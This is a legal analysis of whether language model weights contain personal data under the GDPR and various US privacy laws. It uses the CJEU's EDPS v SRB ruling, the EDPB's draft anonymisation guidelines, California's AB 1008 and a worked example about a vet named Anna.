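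A model may contain personal data about people who were not in the data its developer used. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) describes a way to train an existing model further on health data without it memorising direct or indirect identifying details. Its legal discussion concludes that the resulting model still isn't anonymous, because the original model may reproduce personal data from its earlier training. On this reasoning, hardly any company that adapts a web-trained model could claim anonymity unless the original developer had already achieved it. The EDPB's test is formally case by case, but for models trained on the open web it comes close to a general rule that they are not anonymous. That agrees with Hamburg's report that models did not generally meet the test in practice.

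Failing the test doesn't make a model unlawful. It only means that the GDPR applies to it.

### Anna's four outputs under this view

Output A, the email address, counts against the developer's claim of anonymity if a user can obtain it with reasonable effort. An authority would want to see the prompt. If the user asked for the contact details of the vet in that town, the model has failed the query condition. If the user pasted the address into the conversation first, the output is not evidence of what the weights contain.

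Output B, "The vet in that town has epilepsy", closely resembles the OLAF press release. Neither contains a name, but a person with local or professional knowledge would recognise the subject at once. Finding the town's only vet is easier than looking through 70 research projects. If the model learned about the epilepsy from Anna's post and outputs it in response to an ordinary question, the weights contain personal data about her.

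In one passage of the opinion, the EDPB tells authorities to check that no output relates to the people in the training data. Anna is one of those people, and output C, the guess about her back, relates to her. Taken literally, the passage would disqualify almost any capable language model, because a user can ask for a guess about anybody. The 2026 draft avoids this problem by comparing models trained with and without a person's data. Under that comparison, output C is not evidence that the weights hold data about Anna.

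Output D, the false conviction, could in principle count toward treating the weights as personal data, since the EDPB's test also covers inaccurate personal data. The point Nolte and colleagues make about blurred pictures covers a nearly correct version of Anna's email address, which could still lead to her, but not an accusation that matches nothing in the training text. D therefore counts only if training on text about Anna made the model more likely to produce it. Otherwise, the people running the chatbot have to deal with it as a serious defect in the chatbot's answers.

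## The view that it depends on who holds the model

Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, a model available only to employees can pass a test that a public model fails. The relative reading of the GDPR takes this idea further. On this reading, the same information can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another at the same time, because only one of them can realistically identify the person it concerns. On the competing absolute reading, information is personal data for everyone as long as anyone can identify the person. The reading that applies determines whose ability to identify people a developer's evidence must cover.

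### The bank shareholders' comments

The CJEU had to choose in September 2025, in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (EDPS v SRB). In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, wrote down the capital of the Spanish bank Banco Popular and sold the bank. It later invited the former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation.

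People had to register with proof of their identity and of what they had owned. They then answered questions on an online form, and software attached a random 33-digit code to each comment. 2,855 people submitted 23,822 comments. The SRB passed 1,104 of these, with their codes, to Deloitte, the firm that had valued the shareholders' losses, and asked whether the valuation still held. The SRB kept the registration data, so only the SRB could connect a code to a name. The comments were therefore pseudonymised, like the coded hospital file to which Veale and colleagues compared a model.

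Some of the commenters complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for EU institutions, agreed that the SRB had failed in its duty to inform them. The SRB replied that Deloitte had received no personal data. The EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

In its pleading, the EDPS (2025) argued that the comments remained personal data because the SRB could identify their authors, even if Deloitte had no access to the table matching codes to names. The EDPB joined the case on the same side and warned that otherwise organisations could share coded data, publish it or send it outside the EU without restriction. The European Commission supported the SRB.

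The CJEU rejected the absolute reading. Personal data must relate to an identified or identifiable person, so it isn't enough that a key exists somewhere. If coded data always counted as personal, the GDPR's instruction to consider the cost, time and technology needed for identification would be pointless. The court also cited its earlier ruling on the Greek scientist in the OLAF press release, where it had examined whether readers could identify her even though OLAF knew who she was. Some duties, such as informing people, require knowing who they are, so the law cannot impose them on an organisation that has no way of finding out.

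Under the ruling, the comments would be anonymous for Deloitte only if Deloitte could not undo the coding and the coding actually prevented it from identifying the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. The court did not find that either condition was met. The SRB also lost on the point that had started the dispute, its duty to inform people when it collected their comments. It could identify them at that time, so Deloitte's later position was irrelevant to this duty. The court set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back.

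The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data as the GDPR does, and the CJEU interprets the two definitions the same way. Pier Giorgio Chiara, in the case note *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (2025), and the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *It's nothing personal* (2025), both read the ruling as adopting the relative approach.

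### Scania and the next recipient

On its own, this ruling would let a company that cannot identify anyone in a file hand it to someone who can, without the GDPR applying to the company or the handover. The CJEU had largely closed this gap in November 2023, in a dispute between a German association of parts dealers and the truck maker Scania over access to vehicle information.

A vehicle identification number identifies a vehicle, and the manufacturer may not know who owns it. But the registration certificate shows the number next to the holder's name and address. The number is personal data for a dealer who can link it to that person. The CJEU held that it is then indirectly personal data for the manufacturer too, because the manufacturer supplies it to people who can make the link.

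In EDPS v SRB, the CJEU applied the same rule to coded data. If Deloitte were to pass the comments on, they would be personal data for that transfer and for whatever the recipient did with them if "it cannot be ruled out" that the recipient has reasonable means of tracing the people who wrote them. This test is strict because the sender would have to exclude that possibility, which matters for developers that publish their weights.

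### The prompt as a key

David Rosenthal of the Swiss law firm VISCHER had already applied the relative reading to chatbots in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024). Data protection law imposes duties on people and organisations for what they do, so he considers it a mistake to ask whether a model is subject to that law without specifying who holds the model and how they use it.

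Rosenthal rejects Hamburg's view that models never contain personal data. GPT-4o reliably gave Donald Trump's date of birth when he queried the model directly, without any special attack, and he asks where else the date could have come from. But a user can get such information only through an output, which requires a prompt, so he treats the prompt as one of the means of identification. He compares a model to a vault full of personal data. In his view, someone who has the vault but not the key has no data protection duties towards the people whose data is inside, except perhaps a duty not to give the vault to someone who has the key.

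He turns this into three steps:

1. Establish who writes the prompts and who sees the answers.
2. Ask whether these people are reasonably likely to enter prompts that bring out personal data not already in the prompt, and whether they could tell whom it concerns. Their interest in doing so counts as well as their ability.
3. Vary the wording of the question and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance there is in the choice of each word. If the answer stays the same in substance, the model probably contains it. If it changes, the model was filling a gap.

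His example for the third step is Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. When asked in German for Schrems's birthday, GPT-4o gave 9, 14 and 3 October 1987 at three temperature settings. Rosenthal concludes that the model had retained the month and year and was guessing the day. When he asked about "Maximilian Schrems" instead, it gave 11 October fairly consistently, so what a model appears to contain can depend on the form of the name in the prompt.

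The third step takes much less computing than training a second model without Anna's data, and it would help with output D. If the criminal conviction disappears when a user rephrases the question, the model probably invented it. Output C is harder to judge. The model may answer "back trouble" every time simply because the complaint is common among vets. Rosenthal therefore requires the association to come from the person's name or another identifier. A tester could ask the same question about an invented vet, and if the answer is still back trouble, it has nothing to do with Anna.

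The second step is more doubtful. In Rosenthal's view, the provider of a public chatbot must expect questions about public figures, but it may assume that nobody asks for facts about anyone else until it sees such prompts. Anna is not a public figure, but pet owners look for vets by town and people look up their acquaintances, so a question that leads to output B seems quite likely. His vault comparison is also weak, because Deloitte lacked a table that the SRB kept locked away, whereas anyone may be able to get the data out of a model by typing an ordinary sentence.

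Rosenthal also assumes that models retain mainly what appears often in their training data. He notes that GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, although its developer fed it about 45 terabytes of text, and concludes that most details must be lost. But the ratio gives little indication of which details survive, and KC and colleagues list rare or unique sequences among the things that models tend to memorise.

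Finally, he reverses the burden of proof. A person or an authority making a claim about a model's contents would have to show that the model's audience is likely to use a revealing prompt, and that the model actually contains the information. This is difficult to reconcile with the GDPR's accountability rule for the developer, which trained on personal data and must demonstrate that it complied with the law. It is more defensible for a company that only uses the model, because the accountability rule binds that company only if it handles personal data, and whether it does is the point in dispute.

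### The EDPB's draft after the ruling

After losing the argument in court, the EDPB based its draft anonymisation guidelines on the ruling. In the consultation version of 7 July 2026, which it can still revise, the EDPB accepts that information may be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The first step in an assessment is therefore to establish for whom the data is supposed to be anonymous. If the holder wants to use the data only internally, its own perspective counts. If it wants to let anyone use the data, the perspective of everyone who will have access counts too. The perspective of people who have no realistic way of getting the data does not count.

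The EDPB normally assesses each holder by its own ability to identify people, with two exceptions. A specific duty may require another perspective, as the SRB's duty to inform people did. An organisation that handles data on someone else's behalf is judged by its client's ability, because otherwise companies could escape the law by outsourcing. For example, an agency that analyses customer records for a retailer is judged by the retailer's ability, while a research institute that receives coded patient records from a hospital and decides for itself what to do with them is judged by its own. A cloud provider that runs a model for a client should likewise be judged by the client's ability.

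A holder's abilities include what others could do for it. One party may have the data, another the background knowledge and a third the technical skill, and the EDPB wants the holder to assess how likely it is that this "chain" of means will be combined. The EDPB also adopts the Scania rule on recipients.

Because it can be hard to work out what everyone is able to do, the EDPB offers two approaches. Under the contextual approach, the holder examines each relevant party's access, knowledge and resources. This follows the legal standard closely, but a holder that overlooks someone's abilities may wrongly conclude that its data is anonymous. Under the simplified approach, the holder asks whether anyone could identify a person if they had the data and everything else that might help. The likely mistake here is treating anonymous data as personal. A holder can also start with the simplified approach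 and then examine in context only the problems it finds. The same three technical criteria apply in every case.

A developer can use the simplified approach to prove that its model is anonymous. The approach is not a second legal standard, and a critic cannot use it to prove that the model contains personal data.

The EDPB includes criminals in its list of possible attackers, but a holder needs to consider illegal means only if there is concrete evidence of a risk, such as weak enforcement, gains that outweigh the risk of punishment, poorly protected data or earlier breaches in comparable situations. In one example, a research institute concludes that if hackers stole its table of coded patient records, the table would be very unlikely to reach anyone who knows the patients and knows that their records are in it. The possibility of theft therefore doesn't by itself make the table personal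 data.

The EDPB and Rosenthal disagree about motive. Rosenthal thinks people with no interest in identifying someone will reasonably make no effort to do so. The EDPB replies that a holder can identify someone by accident or negligence, or because an outsider forces them to. It takes the information's value to the holder into account only by weighing it against the cost, effort and risk of identifying the person. Typing a question into a model takes almost no effort, so even mild curiosity may be enough. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make scattered public information easier to gather, which would enable more people to identify someone.

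The EDPB gives contracts less weight than legal bans because the parties can renegotiate a contract or simply ignore it.

### Three holders of the same weights

Suppose a developer's model has retained Anna's forum post well enough to reproduce it when asked a suitable question, and three parties hold copies of the weights.

The developer is in much the same position as the SRB. As long as it keeps the training text, it can look up Anna's post, enter the opening words and compare the result. Deleting the text would make this harder, but the post may still be online. If the developer runs a public chatbot, it must also consider all its users, who include Anna's neighbours and clients. Rosenthal says that his approach offers such providers only limited relief. The developer still needs evidence that neither ordinary nor determined users can obtain outputs A or B.

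The ruling on the SRB's duty to inform people may not settle what the developer must tell Anna at the outset. The SRB collected comments from the people who wrote them, but the developer copied Anna's post from a website, and the GDPR has a separate rule for data not obtained from the person it is about.

A freight company uses a copy of the model on its own server to summarise delivery contracts. Staff paste a contract into a form, and software adds a fixed instruction. The contracts contain names, so the company is handling personal data, but this data comes from its own documents. In Rosenthal's view, the model contains no personal data for this company, because nobody there is going to ask it about a vet. The EDPB's draft could lead to the same result for different reasons, namely that staff cannot enter their own questions or copy the weights, and that the server is secure. If the company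 replaced the form with an open chat window, the answer could change, particularly if an employee lived in Anna's town.

The freight company's burden of proof is therefore manageable. It needs records of who can use the model, for what purposes and with which safeguards. It doesn't have to know what a model it didn't train has retained about Anna. The Hamburg authority took roughly this approach when it audited LLMoin.

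The relative reading has an odd consequence here. If Anna writes to the freight company to ask whether its model holds personal data about her, her request could create that personal data. Before her letter arrived, the company could say that nobody there would ever ask the model about her, but the letter gives the company her name, which might work as a prompt. The company's safest answer is to show that its staff could not have entered her name, which again makes its technical controls more important than its intentions.

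The third party is an anonymous downloader who got the weights from a public website. In Rosenthal's view, the downloader has no personal data if they leave the file unopened and don't know how to run it, or if they use the model only to write code. They do have personal data if they ask it about the vet in Anna's town. Nobody else can tell which case applies, and the downloader's plans may change. The EDPB would probably give little weight to a programmer's lack of interest in Anna, since the programmer could ask the model about the vet at any time.

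The developer that published the weights cannot rule out that some downloaders will be able to recover Anna's post and recognise her, so under EDPS v SRB and Scania the weights are personal data for the act of publishing them, whichever kind of person this downloader is. To avoid this result, the developer must show that even a skilled downloader using the model without filters could not recover such posts. For openly published models, the relative reading therefore requires about as much proof as the EDPB's 2024 test. In practice, the burden also stays with the publisher, because authorities have little chance of tracing thousands of anonymous downloaders.

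### The dispute over the legal definition

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have written the relative reading into the GDPR. Information would not have been personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, even if someone else could. This part was close to what the CJEU had decided two months earlier. But information would also not have become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify the person, which is hard to reconcile with Scania. A website that hosts other developers' weights and never runs them could have argued that the files were not personal data for it, no matter how much personal data its users could extract from them.

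The Commission also asked for the power to set criteria for adequate pseudonymisation itself, through secondary legislation. The EDPB and EDPS objected to both changes in their joint opinion of February 2026. As quoted in IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they wanted the definition to state "what personal data is, instead of what it is not", and expected the negative wording to increase legal uncertainty. They also argued that the Commission should not decide when coded data stops being personal, because that decision determines the law's scope.

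The proposal's supporters have a reasonable case. Business federations from eleven countries, including Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, told EU lawmakers in a joint letter that dropping the new definition was "not a good idea" and would undermine some of the package's most important simplifications (D9+ business federations, 2026). *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary on the law and economics site Truth on the Market, objects that member states were giving more power of interpretation to the regulators whose "maximalist readings" had made reform necessary. This distrust has some basis, since the EDPB had argued for the absolute reading in court and lost. A firm that receives coded data it cannot decode also has good reason to want the answer in the law itself.

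The EDPB's draft has since weakened the complaint by accepting the relative reading, although its caution about motives and contracts removes some of the relief. A clear statement of the CJEU's ruling would have given businesses more certainty without lowering protection much. The sentence about later recipients is harder to defend because it would have removed the main safeguard against passing data to someone who can decode it.

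Member states dropped the new definition and the Commission's power to set criteria at an early stage, in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which circulated on 20 February. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France was pleased to keep the current definition as the CJEU's most recent case law interprets it. Poland also welcomed the deletion but remained open to solving the problem another way.

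The alternative was a rule on pseudonymisation, a new Article 29a that the Council of the EU described in a working paper preceding the final position. It would move some of the explanatory text on "means reasonably likely to be used" into the binding articles. It would also require the EDPB to issue an opinion on how to determine whether pseudonymisation effectively prevents anyone but the controller from identifying people. This would keep the relative reading, but the EDPB rather than the Commission would work out the details.

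The member states adopted their negotiating mandate, document ST 14756/2026, on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, it keeps the definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. It also contains provisions on AI training. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The German objections he describes concern cookie rules and the lack of a prior impact assessment, so the vote does not show that these countries wanted a different definition.

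The European Parliament could still reopen the question. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts of the package, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). noyb, the campaign group that Schrems chairs, scored each amendment by whether it would strengthen or weaken privacy. The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, scored lowest, and its proposals include limiting the scope of privacy protections. The Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left scored clearly positive. The scores come from a campaign group, but they suggest that a narrower definition still has support in Parliament. Rudl expected Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Until Parliament and the member states agree a text and the changes take effect, the existing definition, as the CJEU interpreted it in EDPS v SRB, applies to models.

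## American law and the case for a narrower standard

The GDPR gives Europeans a single definition of personal data, though they disagree about how to apply it. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and Congress, federal agencies and state legislatures have each defined personal information for their own purposes. Some of these definitions list identifiers, while others are nearly as broad as the GDPR's. A developer that wants to show its model contains no personally identifiable information (PII) must therefore first choose a definition.

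### From lists of identifiers to "linkable" data

All fifty states have laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and these laws contain the narrowest definitions of personal data. California's mainly covers a person's name combined with another item on a list, such as a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, a bank card number with its security code, or medical information. An email address counts only with a password or security answer that opens the account. The list suits a law meant to warn people in time to protect their money and accounts, but it leaves out Anna's email address by itself.

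Federal agencies use a much broader definition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards for the government, and its 2010 guide to protecting PII, Special Publication 800-122, covers details that can be used to "distinguish or trace" who someone is, such as a name, and anything "linked or linkable" to a person, such as their medical or employment history (quoted in Acharya and Shrestha, 2025, *A Comparative Study of Light-Weight Language Models for PII Masking*). In NIST's usage, information is linkable if someone could possibly connect it with other information about the same person. Circular A-130, the White House budget office's rules for managing federal information, has used similar wording since 2016, and it cautions that information can become PII later, when other information becomes available. Under both documents "the vet in that town"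 could be PII, but they cover the government's own records, not a private developer's model.

The privacy rule under HIPAA, the 1996 federal law on health insurance and medical records, offers hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify patient data:

- **Safe harbour:** the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, email addresses, most dates more exact than a year and most places smaller than a state. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains.
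- **Expert determination:** a qualified expert finds, and documents, that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying the patient is very small, even with other reasonably available information.

The safe harbour is the best-known American list of identifiers, but its last item is "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". The health department's guidance gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as current president of a state university. "The vet in that town" is the same kind of description, so a hospital would have to remove it, although no software could find every such phrase. The expert route is closer still to European law, because it depends on who receives the data, as the relative reading does, and a "very small" risk is not far from an "insignificant" one. But HIPAA covers only health care providers, insurers and the companies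 that handle data for them, so it does not apply to what Anna wrote on a forum.

In a 2012 report, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, made privacy recommendations for companies in general. They covered data that a company could reasonably link to a specific consumer, computer or device. They did not cover data if the company took reasonable steps to de-identify it, publicly promised not to re-identify it, and barred recipients by contract from re-identifying it.

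California later wrote these three steps into the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018. The act, as reproduced in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), also requires that nobody could reasonably use deidentified information to infer things about a particular consumer. Promises count for more under the act than in the EDPB's guidance, which treats contracts only as a complement to technical measures. A licence that forbids downloaders to extract personal information could help a developer in California if the weights also meet the inference condition.

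The CCPA's definition of personal information covers anything that identifies, relates to or describes a particular consumer or household, or that someone could reasonably link to one, even indirectly. Its examples include email addresses, browsing history, employment information and inferences about a person's character. Including households makes the definition wider than the GDPR's in one respect. But it excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public, whereas under the GDPR personal data remains personal after publication.

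Definitions vary even within California. State agencies follow one that covers information that "identifies or describes an individual" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1798.3*), and the state's older law on customer records has another (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

### What an ordinary person could work out

Federal appeals courts have had to choose between the narrow and broad ideas in cases about online video. Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA) in 1988, after a newspaper published a list of films that the family of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. The act forbids video providers from disclosing information that identifies a person as having requested particular videos, and it lets customers claim at least $2,500 each. Websites now routinely send advertising and analytics companies data on what people watch, usually with a code in place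 of a name. The courts disagree about whether such a code identifies the viewer if only the recipient can interpret it.

In Yershov v Gannett (2016), the *USA Today* app sent the software company Adobe the titles of videos a man watched, his phone's identification number and its location. The First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, held that this could be PII because it was reasonably and foreseeably likely to reveal to Adobe what he had watched. The judges gave the example of a football referee who announces a foul by number 12, which tells everyone with a programme who the player is.

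Two months later, in a case about the children's channel Nickelodeon, the Third Circuit held that PII means only information that would readily let an ordinary person identify someone's viewing. Internet addresses and browser details passed to Google did not qualify. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, adopted the same test in Eichenberger v ESPN (2017). In that case, the sports broadcaster had sent Adobe the serial number of a viewer's streaming device.

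The Second Circuit in New York joined them in May 2025, in Solomon v Flipps Media. The plaintiff subscribed to FITE TV, a streaming service that shared information with another company whenever she watched a video, according to Inside Class Actions' *Second Circuit Affirms VPPA Dismissal* (2025). The service sent Meta her Facebook ID and a string of computer code containing the video's title, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Limits VPPA Liability But Caveats Remain*. Perkins Coie's *Second Circuit Clarifies VPPA Scope for Pixel Tracking Cases* notes that the court rejected the First Circuit's test. Its main reason, according to Midpage's *Detrina Solomon v. Flipps Media, Inc* (2025), was that a company's liability should depend on what it discloses, not on how skilled the recipient is. The Second Circuit soon applied the narrower test again in a case against the National Football League,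 as Morgan Lewis' *Second Circuit 'Shuts the Door' on Meta Pixel VPPA Claims* (2025) reports. A trial judge also used it to dismiss a claim against the NBA, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *Consumer's Privacy Claim Against NBA and Its Website Rejected, Again*.

The CJEU reached the opposite result on internet addresses in Breyer, less than four months after the Nickelodeon ruling. The ordinary-person test resembles the "average reader" test that the CJEU rejected in the OLAF press release case.

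The Second Circuit's reasoning protects a company from liability for recipients' abilities that it knows nothing about. That is fair when the company doesn't know the recipient, but FITE TV had installed Meta's tracking code, and the data was useful to Meta because Meta could interpret it. Identifying the plaintiff also took little skill. Anyone can reach a person's Facebook profile by typing their ID after "facebook.com/", though the court did not think an ordinary person would manage it.

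The courts did not design this test for language models, but its result is clear. Nobody can read anything in a file of weights without special tools, so only outputs could count as PII. A developer would reach Hamburg's conclusion without having to defend Hamburg's account of tokens. For outputs, the test is stricter than a list of identifiers because it covers plain descriptions. Most people who read that "the vet in that town has epilepsy" could find Anna with one web search and no special skill. A software search for identifiers would miss that description, though it would find codes that only companies can interpret, which the ordinary-person test leaves out.

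### California's clause on AI systems

California has addressed AI models directly, in Assembly Bill 1008. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) describes two changes that the bill's June 2024 version would have made to the CCPA. Personal information could exist in "the model weights of artificial neural networks", and information that a business had scraped from websites in bulk would no longer count as publicly available.

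Industry associations objected to both. They argued that weights are mathematical values that contain no personal data, and that including them would make deletion requests difficult or impossible to handle. On scraping, they argued that public information remains public when a program collects it, and that the change would violate the constitutional right to receive and share information.

Bauer-Kahan replied that generative models can recite large parts of their training data. She also compared text-generating AI to a .zip file, arguing that a business could compress personal information into a language model and send the model to a buyer, and that the law should treat this like sending a compressed spreadsheet. The comparison works for a model built to carry particular records, but less well for one trained on the whole web, because its developer does not know whether it has kept Anna's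 post.

She nevertheless agreed to amend the bill. The amendments removed the scraping clause and replaced "model weights" with "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". An industry association, CCIA (2024), still asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that the new wording was inaccurate and that the bill did not define "AI systems". Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024.

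The clause only adds an entry to a list of formats in which personal information can exist, which also includes paper documents, vinyl records and encrypted files. A developer still has to ask whether the information itself meets the CCPA's definition. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024) told the board of the state's privacy agency that the bill restated existing law, under which people can already demand access, deletion and correction when an AI system holds their information.

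The wording also leaves open whether the information is in the weights. Francis, Do and Gray point out in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that a "system" may include the user interface and other software around the model. They cite a legislative analysis that suggests four ways to comply with a deletion request: filtering the system's inputs and outputs, leaving the person's information out of the training data, training the model further so it stops producing the information, and editing the weights directly. If filtering is enough, the legislature was probably more concerned with what a chatbot tells its users than with what its weights retain. Francis and colleagues add that a filter may not be enough if the model itself contains personal information, because a company has to keep the information to block it.

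### California and Congress since 2024

Francis and colleagues expected the state's attorney general or privacy agency to settle the question. Judging by public actions since then, regulators appear to have focused on other issues. New CCPA regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and JD Supra's *California Privacy in 2026* (2026) lists cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making tools among what regulators will now examine. The regulations do not define when weights contain personal information. The early 2026 enforcement cases described in Paul Weiss' *California Privacy Updates* (2026) involved a streaming provider, a company serving youth sports and schools, and a maker of connected vehicles.

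The legislature has been more active. A law on training data, passed in the same session as AB 1008, requires developers to disclose whether their datasets include personal information as the CCPA defines it (California Legislature, 2024). Because that definition excludes publicly available information, a developer that scraped Anna's post could argue that it doesn't have to count the post as personal information in its disclosure.

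In September 2026 California also extended its right to deletion. The existing right covers only what a business collected from the person making the request, which excludes nearly everything in a web-scraped training set. Senate Bill 923, in the text given by CalMatters (2026), covers any personal information that a business has collected about a person, whatever the source. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sourcepoint's *California's 2027 Privacy Bills Explained* (2026). A business may keep a record of the request and the minimum data needed to keep the information deleted, which CalPrivacy's *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026) calls a suppression list. The provision seems to permit a small file for an output filter to use. It is much less clear that a developer could leave the information in the weights, since the business must still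 delete it "from its records", and nobody has decided whether weights are records.

The exception for public information remains the larger gap. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *SB 923 (Becker)* (2026) that the exception lets businesses keep data they scrape from the internet. The committee blamed the part that covers information someone else has passed on, if the person who first disclosed it did not restrict it to a specific audience. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2026) would have removed that part, but another committee held the bill back on 13 August. The bill would not have helped Anna much, because she published the post herself.

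On 22 April 2026 House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, which would displace state consumer privacy laws, presumably including California's AI clause. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*, describe it as the first major federal consumer privacy bill in years. It would let people see, correct and delete their data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*.

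Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* finds that the bill mostly follows the framework shared by most states with comprehensive privacy laws. Virginia's law, a model for many of the others, covers information linked or reasonably linkable to an identified or identifiable person and excludes publicly available information. A federal law on that pattern would define personal data much as Europe does, but would not apply to much of the web text that developers train on.

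It is unclear whether the bill will pass. When a House subcommittee debated it on 3 June, critics said it would weaken stronger state laws (IANS, *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data*, 2026). Kerry thinks its broad override of state law makes a bipartisan agreement difficult (*Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, 2026). The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

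### The case for the identifier standard

No American statute applies a plain identifier standard to a model's weights, so supporters of that standard have to build their case from rules written for other purposes. Their most practical argument is that the standard can be tested. Email addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers have recognisable formats, so a developer can generate a million answers, search them with software and report how many real identifiers came out. An auditor who repeats the test should get a similar number, whereas two auditors could easily disagree about whether a description such as "the vet in that town" identifies anyone.

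The standard is also predictable, because a developer knows on the day of release what it has to look for. Under the EDPB's test, the same weights can become personal data years later. A small developer can plan for a fixed list of checks more easily than for every future attacker. The Second Circuit had a similar concern when it refused to make a company's liability depend on the recipient's skills.

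Supporters can add that identifiers do the most immediate damage. A fraudster needs account and identity numbers, and a stalker needs a phone number or home address. If testing budgets are limited, it makes sense to spend them first on details that a stranger can use at once. But this argument covers only some harms. Knowing about Anna's epilepsy would not help anyone empty her bank account, but she could lose clients or insurance cover if it were disclosed. California's breach law lists medical information alongside card numbers. A stalker could also use output B, because it leads to her workplace.

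The last argument for the identifier standard is that it would not turn every model into regulated data. The European test comes close to doing so for models trained on the open web, which affects everyone who stores or copies them. But a standard that counted every full name would do the same, since any capable chatbot can name heads of government and film stars. Supporters therefore need a further limit, such as the breach laws' requirement of a name plus a sensitive detail, or the CCPA's exception for public information. Each limit makes the standard easier to meet but leaves fewer people protected.

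The main drawback of the narrower test is that a search for identifiers can miss personal information that others could infer from the remaining text. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* that even when software had masked over 90 percent of personal details in documents, protection against inference fell as low as 33 percent. The arguments from testing and predictability are therefore stronger reasons to require identifier searches than to accept a clean search as proof that a model reveals nothing about anyone.

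### Different duties for identified and identifiable people

The law professors Paul Schwartz and Daniel Solove propose keeping the broad definition but varying the duties that apply to the information it covers. In *The PII Problem* (2011), they criticise three American approaches. The Video Privacy Protection Act is circular, because it defines personally identifiable information as information that identifies a person without explaining when information does so. Other laws protect only non-public information, although public information can also identify people. Data breach laws list specific types of data, and these lists are easy to apply but leave out anything the legislature did not think of.

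Their alternative places information on a scale by the risk of identification. Information about an identified person singles that person out. Information about an identifiable person could do so, but this is not particularly likely. Information that carries only a remote risk of identification is non-identifiable and needs no protection. Information that is identifiable in form moves into the identified category if there is a substantial risk that someone will link it to a specific person.

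Schwartz and Solove would apply full privacy duties only to identified information. For identifiable information, they would keep the duties of security, transparency and data quality but drop the rights of notice, access and correction. An organisation that holds only coded records would otherwise have to identify the people in them to answer their requests, which would leave those people with less privacy. In *Reconciling Personal Information in the United States and European Union* (2014), they present the scheme as a compromise. They think American law protects too little information and European law treats identifiable people too much like identified ones.

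European law has since moved partly toward a narrower standard. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that does not need to identify people does not have to collect more information just to comply with the regulation. In EDPS v SRB, the CJEU reasoned that an organisation cannot inform people it has no way of identifying.

The scheme suits models in some respects. A developer whose weights may hold scattered, indirect details about unknown people could be required to secure the weights against extraction and document its tests honestly, without having to search the weights for every person who writes in. The scheme would also avoid the odd result that Anna, by giving her name in her letter to the freight company, creates the personal data she is asking about.

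But under this scheme, someone still has to estimate how likely identification is. The estimate now determines how strict the duties are instead of whether the law applies at all. Schwartz and Solove were writing about databases and online tracking, where the holder can see its records. For a model, the estimate also has to include the chance that anyone can extract the information. Output B formally makes Anna only identifiable, but her town has one vet, so there is almost no doubt about who she is. Schwartz and Solove's rule would move the sentence into the identified category, with the full set of duties, once a user could easily obtain it.

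### Anna's four outputs in America

Suppose Anna lives in California and the developer is large enough for the CCPA to apply. A search for identifiers flags output A, her email address. The CCPA names email addresses as an example of personal information, but she put hers on a public forum, so the developer can rely on the exception for information that people make public themselves. AB 1008 does not change this, because it treats an AI system as a format that personal information can take, and under the exception the address is not personal information in any format. The developer needs a reasonable basis to believe that she published it, so it should be able to show where it got the text and that the forum was open to everyone.

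Output B, the sentence about the vet with epilepsy, passes an identifier search but would probably fail the ordinary-person test. The CCPA's definition covers it, since a reader could reasonably link it to Anna, but the exception applies again because she disclosed the illness herself.

The result would be different if the model had learned about Anna's epilepsy from patient records that a hacker had stolen from a clinic and posted online. Nobody lawfully made those records public, so the sentence would be personal information. AB 1008 confirms that an AI system can hold such information, and from January 2027 Anna could ask the developer to delete it. Output B would be word for word the same in both cases, so the developer would have to trace the sentence to its source to know which rules apply, which is much harder than searching it for identifiers.

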